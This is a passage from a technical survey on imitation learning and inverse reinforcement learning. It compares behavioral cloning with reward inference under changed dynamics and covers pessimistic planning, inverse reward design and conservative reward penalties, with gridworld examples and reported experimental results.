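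One repair is to let the learner act and have the expert label the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, adds those labels to the dataset, refits the policy and repeats. If one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterward, the lost reward grows like $uT\epsilon$. This helps when the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, but the expert must stay available while the learner trains.

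Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain cloning can often avoid quadratic growth too, if it maximizes the log-probability of the recorded actions. Their analysis looks at whole trajectories instead of single steps. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ that includes the expert's. After $n$ demonstrations, the learned policy has a probability of at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$ of disagreeing with the expert anywhere along a new expert trajectory. If they never disagree, they earn the same return. If they do, the learner loses at most $R$, the largest possible total return. The expected loss is therefore at most about

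$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 1.4% of $R$, however long the task is. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$. Foster and colleagues tested this with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scaling the rewards so that the total didn't depend on the length of the task. Longer tasks didn't change the loss for the robot and slightly reduced it in the game.

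The result requires the policy to use the same rule at every time step. If the policy needs separate instructions for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. This is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which finds that even methods that can query the expert can't beat cloning in the worst case. Foster and colleagues also prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert acts randomly.

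Continuous actions can be much harder to copy. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for a broad class of cloning methods, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't help. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a case where the error can grow as $2^T$ over $T$ steps. Committing to chunks of $k$ actions reduces this to $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the policy predicts the whole chunk well. For a 20-step task, chunks of five reduce the growth factor from about a million to 1,296. In that paper's setting, choosing each action from an earlier state works just as well.

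### Why these bounds don't cover new dynamics

All of these bounds compare the learner with the expert in the environment where the expert acted. In a new environment, the cloned policy's loss has two sources:

$$J'(\pi^*) - J'(\hat\pi) = \big[J'(\pi^*) - J'(\pi_E)\big] + \big[J'(\pi_E) - J'(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The left bracket is the loss from following the expert's old policy when a better one exists. On the path where one attempt in five succeeds, it accounts for the entire loss of 0.78, and more demonstrations from the dry path would not reduce it. None of the cloning bounds includes this loss, because they measure the learner against $\pi_E$.

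The right bracket is the performance lost by copying the expert imperfectly, which the bounds limit only under the old dynamics. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that fitting expert data guarantees a match only near the expert's own trajectories. New dynamics can push a robot off those trajectories before it makes any copying mistake. For example, a side wind can blow a drone away from every position in the data.

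The density ratio that multiplies reward errors can therefore multiply copying errors too. But for a copied policy, this ratio depends only on how the environment changed and on the policy itself, which was fixed beforehand. For a planner, the ratio also depends on the reward errors, because they affect which states it visits.

### One environment or many

Villin and colleagues compared copying and reward inference directly on small random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Their experts were entropy-regularized, and the inferred reward had one number for each state-action pair. For each run, they built ten training environments and gave every method 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. Then they drew 1,000 new environments with random dynamics and recorded the largest loss in any of them.

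Behavioral cloning, ordinary IRL and GAIL (Ho and Ermon's adversarial method) each learned from one environment, picked at random from the ten. RIME trains a single imitation policy on experts from several environments to make it robust to changes. The remaining methods inferred a reward from more than one environment. One cycled through the ten environments. Another, from *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022), picks the environment where the current reward is likely to perform worst. Active IRL, which Villin and colleagues proposed, picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward.

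The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Each "uniform" set came from a search for ten environments that all differed from one another by similar amounts. In the "arbitrary" sets, some environments differed from the rest much more than others did.

| Method | Training environments | Uniform | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
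| Ordinary IRL | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL in rotation | All ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Environment design | Chosen | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Active IRL | Chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, cloning lost 17% less than ordinary IRL in the uniform case and 18% less in the arbitrary case. These gaps are far larger than the standard errors, which were at most 0.18. Cloning did better even though the planner had the exact dynamics of each new environment and the cloned policy did not adapt to them. GAIL's reward did worst, probably because a discriminator retains little information about the task once the learner matches the expert.

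Villin and colleagues also tested sets of environments that all reveal the same information about the reward. With these sets, all the methods performed about equally well on the training environments, and extra environments gave no advantage.

With enough variety in the demonstrations, an inferred reward does less damage than a copied policy. In the uniform case, active IRL's worst loss was less than a fifth of cloning's. But much of this improvement comes from the variety itself, since RIME cut the loss from 15.05 to 4.91 without inferring a reward. A fair baseline for active IRL is therefore closer to 4.91 than to 15.05.

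Choosing the environments carefully made most of the difference, and variety alone was not enough in the arbitrary case. RIME did worse there than plain cloning, and IRL in rotation beat cloning by only 0.42, despite learning from ten environments instead of one.

The sets' names are a poor guide to how different the environments were. The second principal angle measures how much two environments differ in what they leave undetermined about the reward. It averaged 0.57 radians in the arbitrary sets but only 0.03 in the uniform sets, far below the search's target of 0.79. Yet rewards from the uniform sets transferred better. With ten environments, the information they provide together may matter more than the angle between any two of them.

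### Why more demonstrations stop helping

Villin and colleagues' theory explains why IRL from one environment stalls. Suppose the learner picks environments for $n$ rounds and sees $m$ demonstrations in each. After a long enough warm-up, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss under any target dynamics $P$ is at most

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m} \;+\; g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions in the reward that the training environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves this part of the bound. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how strongly the best behavior under $P$ depends on directions that none of the training environments reveals, and $B$ limits the size of the reward. More demonstrations from the same environments can't reduce the part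 with $g_\perp(P)$, which covers errors like the one in the marsh reward. A single training environment usually leaves more directions unrevealed.

The bound is more useful as an explanation than as a forecast. Its hidden constant can grow exponentially with the product of $2RB$ and a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the target falls outside what the training environments reveal. Here $R$ depends on the length of the task and the expert's randomness. With the settings in the experiments, $2RB$ is 404,000, so the numerical guarantee is too loose to be informative unless the training environments cover the target almost entirely. If the expert pursues a slightly different reward from the intended one, the bound also includes a term for the expert's own loss, which more demonstrations don't remove.

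To choose an environment, the algorithm calculates how sensitive each environment's best policy is to small changes in each direction of the reward. If the policy is very sensitive to some direction, a few demonstrations can be enough to estimate the reward in that direction. The algorithm then picks the environment that would add the most information in the directions where it has the least. The theory calls for a warm-up in which the learner tries every environment in turn, but in the experiments, using a third of the demonstrations for a warm-up raised the worst loss in the arbitrary case from 12.63 to 13.63.

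The method also worked in 100 small mazes with three goals. Without a warm-up, it had reached by 20 demonstrations the loss that rotation reached after 100 demonstrations. It often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. An expert stuck in an open area wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the cells there. Successful trips reveal much less about those cells, because the expert heads straight for a goal.

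These results come from problems with a few dozen states, no new kinds of terrain and rewards of limited size. They show that copying beats optimizing a reward inferred from one environment in a fairly mild test, where nothing is as badly overrated as the marsh. They don't show how much variety a large neural network would need before reward inference does better than copying.

### Reversed controls

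Copying does badly when the same action has the opposite effect in the new environment. After the electrician swaps the two-button robot's wires, a copier that starts in the hall keeps pressing green and loses the full return of 9, as does the planner with the shaped reward. The copier's failure is stable and predictable, but it is the largest possible in that environment.

A copied policy can also fail when the robot's body changes. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A policy copied with GAIL was near-optimal on the intact robot, but on the damaged one it failed to move forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on Fu and colleagues' state-only inferred reward turned the robot around and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as much. *OPIRL* (2021)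 repeated the test on its own version of the damaged robot and also found that copied policies failed to move forward.

### A blocked road

Suppose a barrier blocks the road beside the marsh and a paved detour of nine cells opens. The detour returns −9 + 10 = 1. The copier drives up to the barrier and keeps trying to go forward, receiving −1 per step. If an operator stops it after 20 steps, its return is −20, which is 21 less than the detour's. After 100 steps, the difference would be 101. The barrier changes only one cell, but the copier's loss depends mostly on how long it keeps trying before someone stops it.

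A planner can take the detour even with a poor inferred reward. If the inferred reward for each unseen cell is 0 instead of −1, the planner predicts a return of 10 and gets 1, which is still the best return available. But if the detour runs through nine cells of marsh, each with a true reward of −20, the same planner gets −170, which is 150 worse than waiting 20 steps at the barrier.

Fu and colleagues used a small maze where a wall forced the agent to go around on the left during training and on the right during the test. The copied policy scored −29.9 in the test, against −8.45 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained on an inferred reward that depended only on the state scored −8.82, but one trained on a reward that also depended on the action scored −31.2, slightly worse than copying. Both the copied policy and the action-dependent reward favored the now-blocked route.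 So when a route is blocked, an inferred reward helps only if it rewards reaching the destination rather than taking that route.

### A copied action that has become dangerous

Repeating an old action can waste time, as when an agent waits at a barrier, but it can also do serious harm. *oIRL* (2020) describes a test where the gap in a row of lava is in the middle during training and at the right-hand end afterward. An agent that has only learned to head for the middle would walk into the lava.

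Suppose a flood turns the third cell of the expert's road into deep water with a true reward of −100, and the paved detour is open. The copier drives through the water and gets a return of −94, which is 95 worse than the detour. A reward inferred from one environment doesn't help either, because the expert never saw water on the road and the fitted value for it may be 0. In that case the planner computes a return of 6 for the flooded road and 1 for the detour, and drives into the same water. To avoid this, it would need demonstrations from an environment where the expert went out of its way to avoid water.

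## Planning with a set of possible rewards instead of one

The planner that drove into the flood used a reward of 0 for deep water, although the demonstrations fit −100 equally well. It could have kept the whole feasible set, meaning every reward that fits the demonstrations, and looked for a policy that does acceptably under many of them. Lazzati and Metelli compare the objectives such a planner might use. Write $J'_r(\pi)$ for a policy's return in the new environment under reward $r$, and

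$$L(r,\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J'_r(\pi') - J'_r(\pi)$$

for the loss if $r$ is the true reward. Best-case planning solves $\min_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r,\pi)$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the feasible set. In practice this means picking any feasible reward and planning with it, as most IRL algorithms do, and the loss is zero if that reward happens to be the true one. Worst-case planning solves

$$\min_\pi\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{F} \cap \mathcal{B}} L(r,\pi),$$

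where $\mathcal{B}$ is a bounded set of rewards. Average-case planning gives each reward a weight $w(r)$ and solves

$$\min_\pi \int_{\mathcal{F}} w(r)\, L(r,\pi)\, dr.$$

The road beside the marsh shows how much these can differ. Suppose both marsh cells have the same unknown reward, and the weights are uniform over the range assumed for it.

| | Road | Marsh, if cells pay −20 to 0 | Marsh, if cells pay −4 to 0 |
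|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 5 | −10 | 6 |
| Lowest return | 5 | −30 | 2 |
| Largest loss | 5 | 35 | 3 |

With the wide range, the road is better in every row. With the narrow range, the marsh has the higher average return and the smaller maximum loss, so both the average-case and the worst-case objective favor it. The true reward of −20 lies outside that range, and the robot would lose 35.

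Only a planner that maximizes its lowest return stays on the road in both cases. A planner that minimizes its largest loss is less cautious, because avoiding a harmless marsh also counts as a loss. Even with the wide range, a planner that may randomize can cut its largest loss from 5 to about 4.4 by crossing the marsh on one trip in eight.

### Averaging and the mean reward

The average-case objective is simpler than it looks. The best possible return under $r$ doesn't depend on the planner's policy, so the planner can ignore it and maximize the average of $J'_r(\pi)$. A return is a sum of rewards weighted by visits, so the average return over many rewards is the return under their average:

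$$\int w(r) \sum_{s,a} \rho'_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)\, dr = \sum_{s,a} \rho'_\pi(s,a) \int w(r)\, r(s,a)\, dr.$$

The planner can therefore compute one mean reward and plan with that, but this discards the uncertainty. It would then treat a cell whose reward is certainly −1 the same as one whose reward is equally likely to be 99 or −101. If the marsh has its own weight, separate from the road's, and the possible values of that weight are symmetric around zero, the mean reward for a marsh cell is 0, and the planner enters the marsh just as it did with a single fitted reward.

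Lazzati and Metelli prove that even uniform weights over all rewards between −1 and 1 can favor some policies over others. In their example, a robot can stay in one room or move to a second room, where it must remain and choose between two actions. When the discount factor is close to 1, moving is optimal if the better action in the second room has a higher reward than staying in the first. This is true for two thirds of the rewards, although only half of the deterministic policies involve moving.

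They replace these weights with uniform weights over a different set of rewards, defined by limits on the optimal values and on how much worse each action can be than the best one. Every deterministic policy then gets equal weight in the training environment, though not necessarily in a new one. For an optimal expert, the mean reward has a closed form, up to a change of scale:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and took } a \text{ there,} \\ 0 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and took another action,} \\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visited } s, \end{cases}$$

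where $A$ is the number of actions. Lazzati and Metelli call this mean the reward centroid. An algorithm can read it off the demonstrations without knowing the dynamics. If the expert visits 20 states and reaches even the rarest of them in 10% of demonstrations, about 60 demonstrations give the exact centroid with 95% confidence.

### Replaying the expert

No policy can receive more than 1 per step under this reward, so copying the expert is optimal whenever it keeps the agent in states the expert visited, whatever the new dynamics are. The delivery robot on the icy path receives 1 for every attempt to move forward, even when the attempt fails, so it stays on the ice, just as it would if it copied the expert.

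Unlike a copier, the planner has an incentive to return to familiar states after a gust of wind blows it into an unfamiliar one, because each action there gives a reward of only $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. But the same rule leads it through the flood. With four actions, the flooded cell gives a reward of 0.25 instead of 1 for a single step, while the detour gives 0.25 per step for nine steps.

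Lazzati and Metelli tested the method in a 10×10 gridworld with five actions, where the new environment reversed the four arrow keys and left "stay" unchanged. Their expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. They planned with the centroid and compared the resulting policy with the one whose visits to state-action pairs most closely matched the expert's in the original environment. The two policies were similar, and both tended to replay the expert's actions.

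What the agent replays from the demonstration depends on how heavily the planner discounts future rewards. Suppose the expert pressed "right" three times and then stayed put, and the new agent starts where the expert did, with open cells to its left. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best plan under the centroid is to press "left" three times, which earns nothing but takes the agent to the expert's final cell, and then stay there for a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.7, the rewards at the final cell are discounted too much to justify the wait. The agent instead presses "right", which moves it one cell left, presses "left" to return, and repeats this forever. This second plan makes sense only if pressing "right" was itself rewarding for the expert, which the demonstrations cannot rule out.

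These simulations show how the method generalizes, but they don't measure the loss under any true reward. For an entropy-regularized expert, the centroid is $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, again up to scale. This reward transfers poorly, which led Fu and colleagues to add their state-only restriction. Lazzati and Metelli defend using the reward when no such extra assumption is available. Kim and colleagues use a related idea to choose among the rewards that fit their imperfect demonstrators.

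### Why the worst case needs limits

If the reward for a marsh cell could be any number, worst-case planning would give no guidance. Staying on the road could mean missing an arbitrarily large reward, while crossing the marsh could bring an arbitrarily large penalty. Every policy, including every random mixture of the two routes, would have an infinite worst-case loss, so all of them would tie. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for a small example with one decision. Someone therefore has to set limits on the reward, and it is unclear what bias a particular choice of limits introduces. Worst-case planning is also hard to compute, because finding the worst reward for a given policy means maximizing a convex function.

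When the computation is feasible, it produces something that best-case planning lacks, which is a warning that the data are inadequate. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the "uninformativeness" of some feedback for a given purpose as

$$\mathcal{I} = \min_x\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{F}} L(r,x).$$

Here $x$ is what the user needs, such as a policy, a prediction or a reward function, and $L$ is the corresponding loss. If $\mathcal{I}$ is too large, no choice is safe in the worst case, and the user has to gather more feedback or accept weaker guarantees. When the user needs a reward function, the best choice may not fit the feedback. If a cell is either solid ground with reward −1 or bog with reward −21, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is −11, which is wrong in either case.

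The Rob-ReL algorithm handles a narrower problem than planning. It estimates how much a person prefers one given policy to another. In the test, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which meant she preferred always steering right to always steering left by 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the possible values for this preference still ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas an estimate based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

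### A designed reward as evidence

A set of possible rewards can also be inferred from a reward that somebody wrote down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers an engineer who writes a reward with a few training environments in mind. It treats this "proxy" reward as evidence about what the engineer wants, interpreted in light of those environments. A proxy that produces good behavior on a map without lava is not evidence of how the engineer values lava, even if it explicitly gives lava a weight of zero.

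The method takes rewards to be weighted sums of features, so a trajectory $\xi$ has reward $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy weights, $w^*$ the true ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The engineer expects the robot to follow the maximum entropy model, choosing trajectories with probability proportional to $e^{\tilde w^\top \phi(\xi)}$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the resulting behavior in $\tilde M$. The model of the engineer is then

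$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

so a proxy is more likely if it leads to behavior that scores well under the true reward in training. The number $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this around:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

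The normalizing term $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up $\exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi')$ over every proxy the engineer could have written, where $\phi'$ is the average behavior that proxy would have produced. Computing it exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a finite sample of proxies. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories,

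$$Z(w) = \Big(\int e^{w^\top \phi(\xi)}\, d\xi\Big)^{\beta},$$

which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment and records the average features of its own behavior. It then runs IRL as if it had watched $\beta$ expert demonstrations with those features. A more trusted engineer counts as more demonstrations.

On a map with no lava, the lava feature is zero along every trajectory, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor the normalizing term. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the proxy.

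### Planning against the worst sample

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximizing expected reward would waste this uncertainty, for the same reason that averaging does. Their robot draws a set of weight vectors $w_i$ from the posterior and guards against the worst of them. It can do this once for the whole trajectory,

$$\max_\xi\; \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(\xi),$$

or separately at each step,

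$$\max_\xi\; \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \min_i\; w_i^\top \phi(s_t).$$

Using the worst reward sample at each step is more cautious than using the worst sample for the whole trajectory. If one sample assigns −10 to lava and 0 to ice while another does the reverse, a route that crosses one cell of each scores −20 under the per-step method and −10 under the whole-trajectory method.

In a preliminary comparison, the per-step version avoided trouble much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the posterior is approximated with only a finite sample. Suppose there are three new kinds of terrain, and each sampled reward has an independent 20% chance of penalizing each one. With ten samples, there is a 71% chance that every terrain is penalized by at least one sample, which is enough for the per-step version. The chance that at least one of the ten samples penalizes all three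 terrains is only 8%.

Both versions have a flaw that average-case planning doesn't. Adding a constant to a reward never changes how it ranks policies of the same length, but it can change which sample gives the lowest score. Consider two actions and two sampled rewards:

| | Action A | Action B | Lower score favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 5 or 1 | 2 or 3 | B |
| Measured relative to A | 0 or 0 | −3 or 2 | A |
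| Measured relative to B | 3 or −2 | 0 or 0 | B |

In each cell, the first number comes from one sample and the second from the other. The difference between A and B under each sample is the same in all three rows, but the chosen action changes. The reference action scores zero under every sample, so it is chosen unless the alternative scores higher under every sample. Planning to minimize the largest loss would avoid this problem, because a loss compares two policies under the same reward, so any constant added to that reward cancels.

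Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose a reference explicitly. If they set the starting state's reward to zero under every sample, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If they use the average features from training, it tends to act much as it did in training. They also tried correcting for the total reward available in the environment. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps still offered routes like the training ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary by case.

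### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a gridworld with dirt, grass, lava and a target. The robot should reach the target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The outcome measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the easier experiments, the robot had features that indicated each type of terrain. One experiment added lava to the test maps. In another, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in testing one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that treated the proxy as the true reward could head for the lava, because its proxy might rely on the wrong sensor. The posterior assigned equal probability to rewards that relied on the other sensor, so the cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors recognized.

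The harder experiments replaced the indicators with a noisy vector of 50 numbers for each terrain type, and the engineer had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version, the engineer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, valued at 0.1, −0.2 and 1. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as in the easier experiments, because some rewards that would penalize lava's unusual numbers fitted the training behavior equally well. In the other version, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used its output. All the robots did worse in this version because the classifier had no label for lava and was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

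Overall, robots that used the posterior entered lava much less often than those that followed the proxy literally. But counting lava cells measures only the benefit of caution, so a robot that never moved would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, and would, for example, walk around a giant pot of gold. They also warn that the true reward has to be among the candidates. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, a weighted sum of them probably could not express the engineer's preferences, and the posterior would assign high probability to the wrong rewards.

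### Getting a posterior from demonstrations

Lavaland was small enough for the robot to solve planning problems repeatedly during inference. Bayesian IRL, which computes a posterior from demonstrations, has had the same bottleneck. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by modeling uncertainty about the optimal action values $Q^*$ instead of the rewards. Getting from a reward to its optimal action values requires planning, but going the other way takes a single formula:

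$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

A neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action value, along with a vector that determines how strongly any two values are correlated. The method needs these correlations because demonstrations provide information only about differences between action values, so the differences can be well known while the values themselves are very uncertain. The method works from raw pixels in Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done.

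A cautious planner is limited by the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates, which here come from a network that also has to extrapolate. Bajgar and colleagues point out that training shapes the posterior only where there are data, and recommend adding trajectories from outside the demonstrations. Trajectories from the old environment would still not cover the fenced-off marsh.

### When pessimism cannot choose

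A planner that scores each option separately by its lowest plausible reward can have no basis for choosing among them. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove this for selecting one of several answers generated by a language model. Each answer is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The learner has seen labeled examples for other prompts and knows a class of rewards that contains the true one.

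Pessimism works in some of their examples. In one, the possible answers have a fixed order, and the good ones are those up to an unknown cutoff. If at least one candidate is good, the earliest candidate must be good under every remaining reward, so its lowest plausible reward is 1 and the learner picks it.

Their counterexample has two possible answers to each prompt. Each reward in the class has one exceptional prompt, for which only the second answer is guaranteed to be good. The first answer is good for all other prompts. If a prompt is missing from the training data, only the first answer is good under one reward consistent with the data, and only the second is good under another. The lowest plausible reward is therefore 0 for both answers, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer either. Yet always choosing the first answer would be wrong for at most one prompt, and if that prompt is common,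 it will soon appear in the training data.

Hanneke and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm that learns directly which of two answers is better. It compares all the candidates in pairs and picks the one with the most wins. If it compares every good candidate with every bad one correctly, the winner must be good. For example, with three good and seven bad candidates, each good one beats all seven bad ones, while a bad one can beat at most the other six.

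In planning, the counterexample means that a robot choosing between two unfamiliar routes, each terrible under some plausible reward, may score them equally even when the data favor one. The tournament's guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it doesn't help with the marsh, where the data contain no comparisons.

### Asking instead of avoiding

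A person who knows what the marsh is like could resolve the uncertainty with one answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected their posterior to be used mainly for asking such questions. Deciding what to ask is difficult, and *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives small examples in which earlier rules for choosing questions produce poor choices.

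In one example from that 2025 paper, a robot makes two choices in a row without knowing which action is better in either. The first choice gains or loses 2, and the second gains or loses 10. Compared with choosing correctly, the robot could lose up to 24 from the start and up to 20 from the second choice onward. If it asks about the state with the largest possible loss, it will therefore ask about the first choice, even though an answer about the second would reduce the possible loss far more.

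*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes an agent that combines asking a person questions with cautious planning. The method builds on active inverse reward design, in which a person sees several candidate rewards and picks the one that leads to the best behavior in a training environment. The agent groups the environments it encounters into batches. For each batch, it chooses the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and the person answers that question separately for each environment. The agent updates its posterior after each answer and carries it over to the next batch. Meanwhile, it plans with either the lowest sampled reward at each step or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

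In 12×12 gridworlds, an agent that asked about a single environment came close to optimal behavior after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward. With batches of five environments and five questions per batch, it found the reward after 30 answers. With ten environments per batch, it needed only one question, which the person had to answer ten times. As in Villin and colleagues' experiments, much of the improvement came from the variety of environments.

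Another experiment introduced new features with each batch, so the agent kept encountering features it had no information about. It behaved optimally after about 40 answers. While it was still very uncertain, the variance of the cautious planner's reward was almost half that of a planner that maximized the average.

Before the agent had learned the reward, the cautious planners often stayed near the start and earned far less reward than they could have. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and warns that a large enough variance penalty could make a harmful action look best if its outcome is certain. For example, with a penalty equal to the variance, a route with an average return of 5 and a standard deviation of 8 scores −59, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed loss of 50, which scores −50. The cautious planner's losses fell sharply only when the agent had nearly identified the reward,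 by which time the ordinary planner was already optimal.

In these experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered the agent's questions. A real person would have to judge each candidate reward from the behavior it produces, which Liampas expects to be hard without good visualizations. The agent also has to act in new environments before it has collected enough of them to ask about, so asking questions can't prevent a mistake the first time it reaches a marsh.

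## Lowering the learned reward away from the data

The planner enters the marsh because its fitted reward of 0 there is too high. One way to prevent this is to subtract a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a).$$

The penalty $b$ is close to zero where the demonstrations give plenty of evidence and large where they give little. The resulting conservative reward serves much the same purpose as planning against the worst of many possible rewards, but it is a single function, so an ordinary planner can use it unchanged.

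Suppose $b$ is at least as large as the error in $\hat r$ everywhere. The conservative reward then never exceeds the true one, which is Zhao and colleagues' condition for safe planning, and it is too low by at most $2b$. Let $J$ be the true return in the new environment and $\hat\pi$ the planner's policy. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\sum_{s,a} \rho'_\pi(s,a)\, b(s,a).$$

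The expert's road needs no penalty, so if the penalty elsewhere is large enough, the planner earns at least the road's return of 5, whatever the marsh is like.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this principle pessimism and illustrate it with a learner choosing among options it has sampled unevenly. If the learner picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, instead of the highest estimate, its choice falls short of the best option by at most the gap between the best option's true value and that option's lower bound.

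In the earlier example with 50 new paths, the planner almost always leaves the road. If it first subtracts two standard deviations of the error from each path's inferred return, it leaves the road only about 3% of the time.

Pessimism also reduces how much the data have to cover. Without it, the guarantees that Jiang and Xie describe require data on every policy the learner might choose. If the learner chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, and every sequence of actions has a different outcome, the data must cover over a million sequences. A pessimistic learner can match any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover nothing else.

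However, this theory assumes that the data include rewards, so sampling an option more often makes its reward more certain. Demonstrations don't include rewards, and the learned reward can be wrong even in states the expert visited often. For example, a penalty for missing data would not help the two-button robot if its expert had often pressed green in the hall.

### What caution costs on the road

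A penalty of 3 per marsh cell lowers the inferred return of the marsh route from 10 to 4, so the robot stays on the road and earns 5. If the marsh is dangerous, crossing it would have earned −30. If it is harmless, with a true reward of −1 per cell, crossing would have earned 8, which is 3 more than the road. If these are the only two possibilities, staying on the road is better on average when the chance of a dangerous marsh is above 3 in 38, or about 8%.

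Caution does more harm when the familiar route is blocked. If a barrier closes the road, the only other way to the goal is the nine-cell paved detour, which has a true return of 1 and a fitted reward of 0 per cell. With a penalty of 3 per cell, the detour's inferred return is −17, which is still better than the −20 for waiting at the barrier for 20 steps. With a penalty of 5, it is −35, so the robot waits and gets a true return 21 lower than the detour's. Both penalties keep the robot out of the marsh, and the demonstrations provide no evidence about which one to use.

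### Building caution into the inference

In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) lower the reward while inferring it. They call it "reward extrapolation error" when a learned reward misleads an agent outside its data. Their algorithm, also called CLARE, works offline, so it can't try actions in the real environment. It has some expert data and, usually, a second dataset of more varied and often worse behavior.

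CLARE first fits a model of the dynamics to all the data. It then repeats two steps. It improves a policy inside the model using the current reward, and then it adjusts the reward $r$ to reduce the loss

$$L(r) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[\beta\, r] \;+\; Z\,\psi(r).$$

Here $\hat\rho_\pi$ is the policy's occupancy measure in the model, while $\rho_E$ and $\rho_D$ are the frequencies of state-action pairs in the expert data and in all the data. The function $\psi$ penalizes large rewards, and $Z = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_D}[\beta]$ balances the other terms. Reducing this loss lowers the reward on the pairs the policy visits in the model and raises it on the expert's pairs. Each recorded pair also has a weight $\beta(s,a)$, which raises its reward further if positive and lowers it if negative. If all the weights are zero, CLARE is maximum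 entropy IRL in a learned model.

To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues derive a bound on how much worse than the expert a policy $\pi$ can be. Let $T$ be the true dynamics, $\hat T$ the model and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With rewards between −1 and 1 and the return scaled to an average per step,

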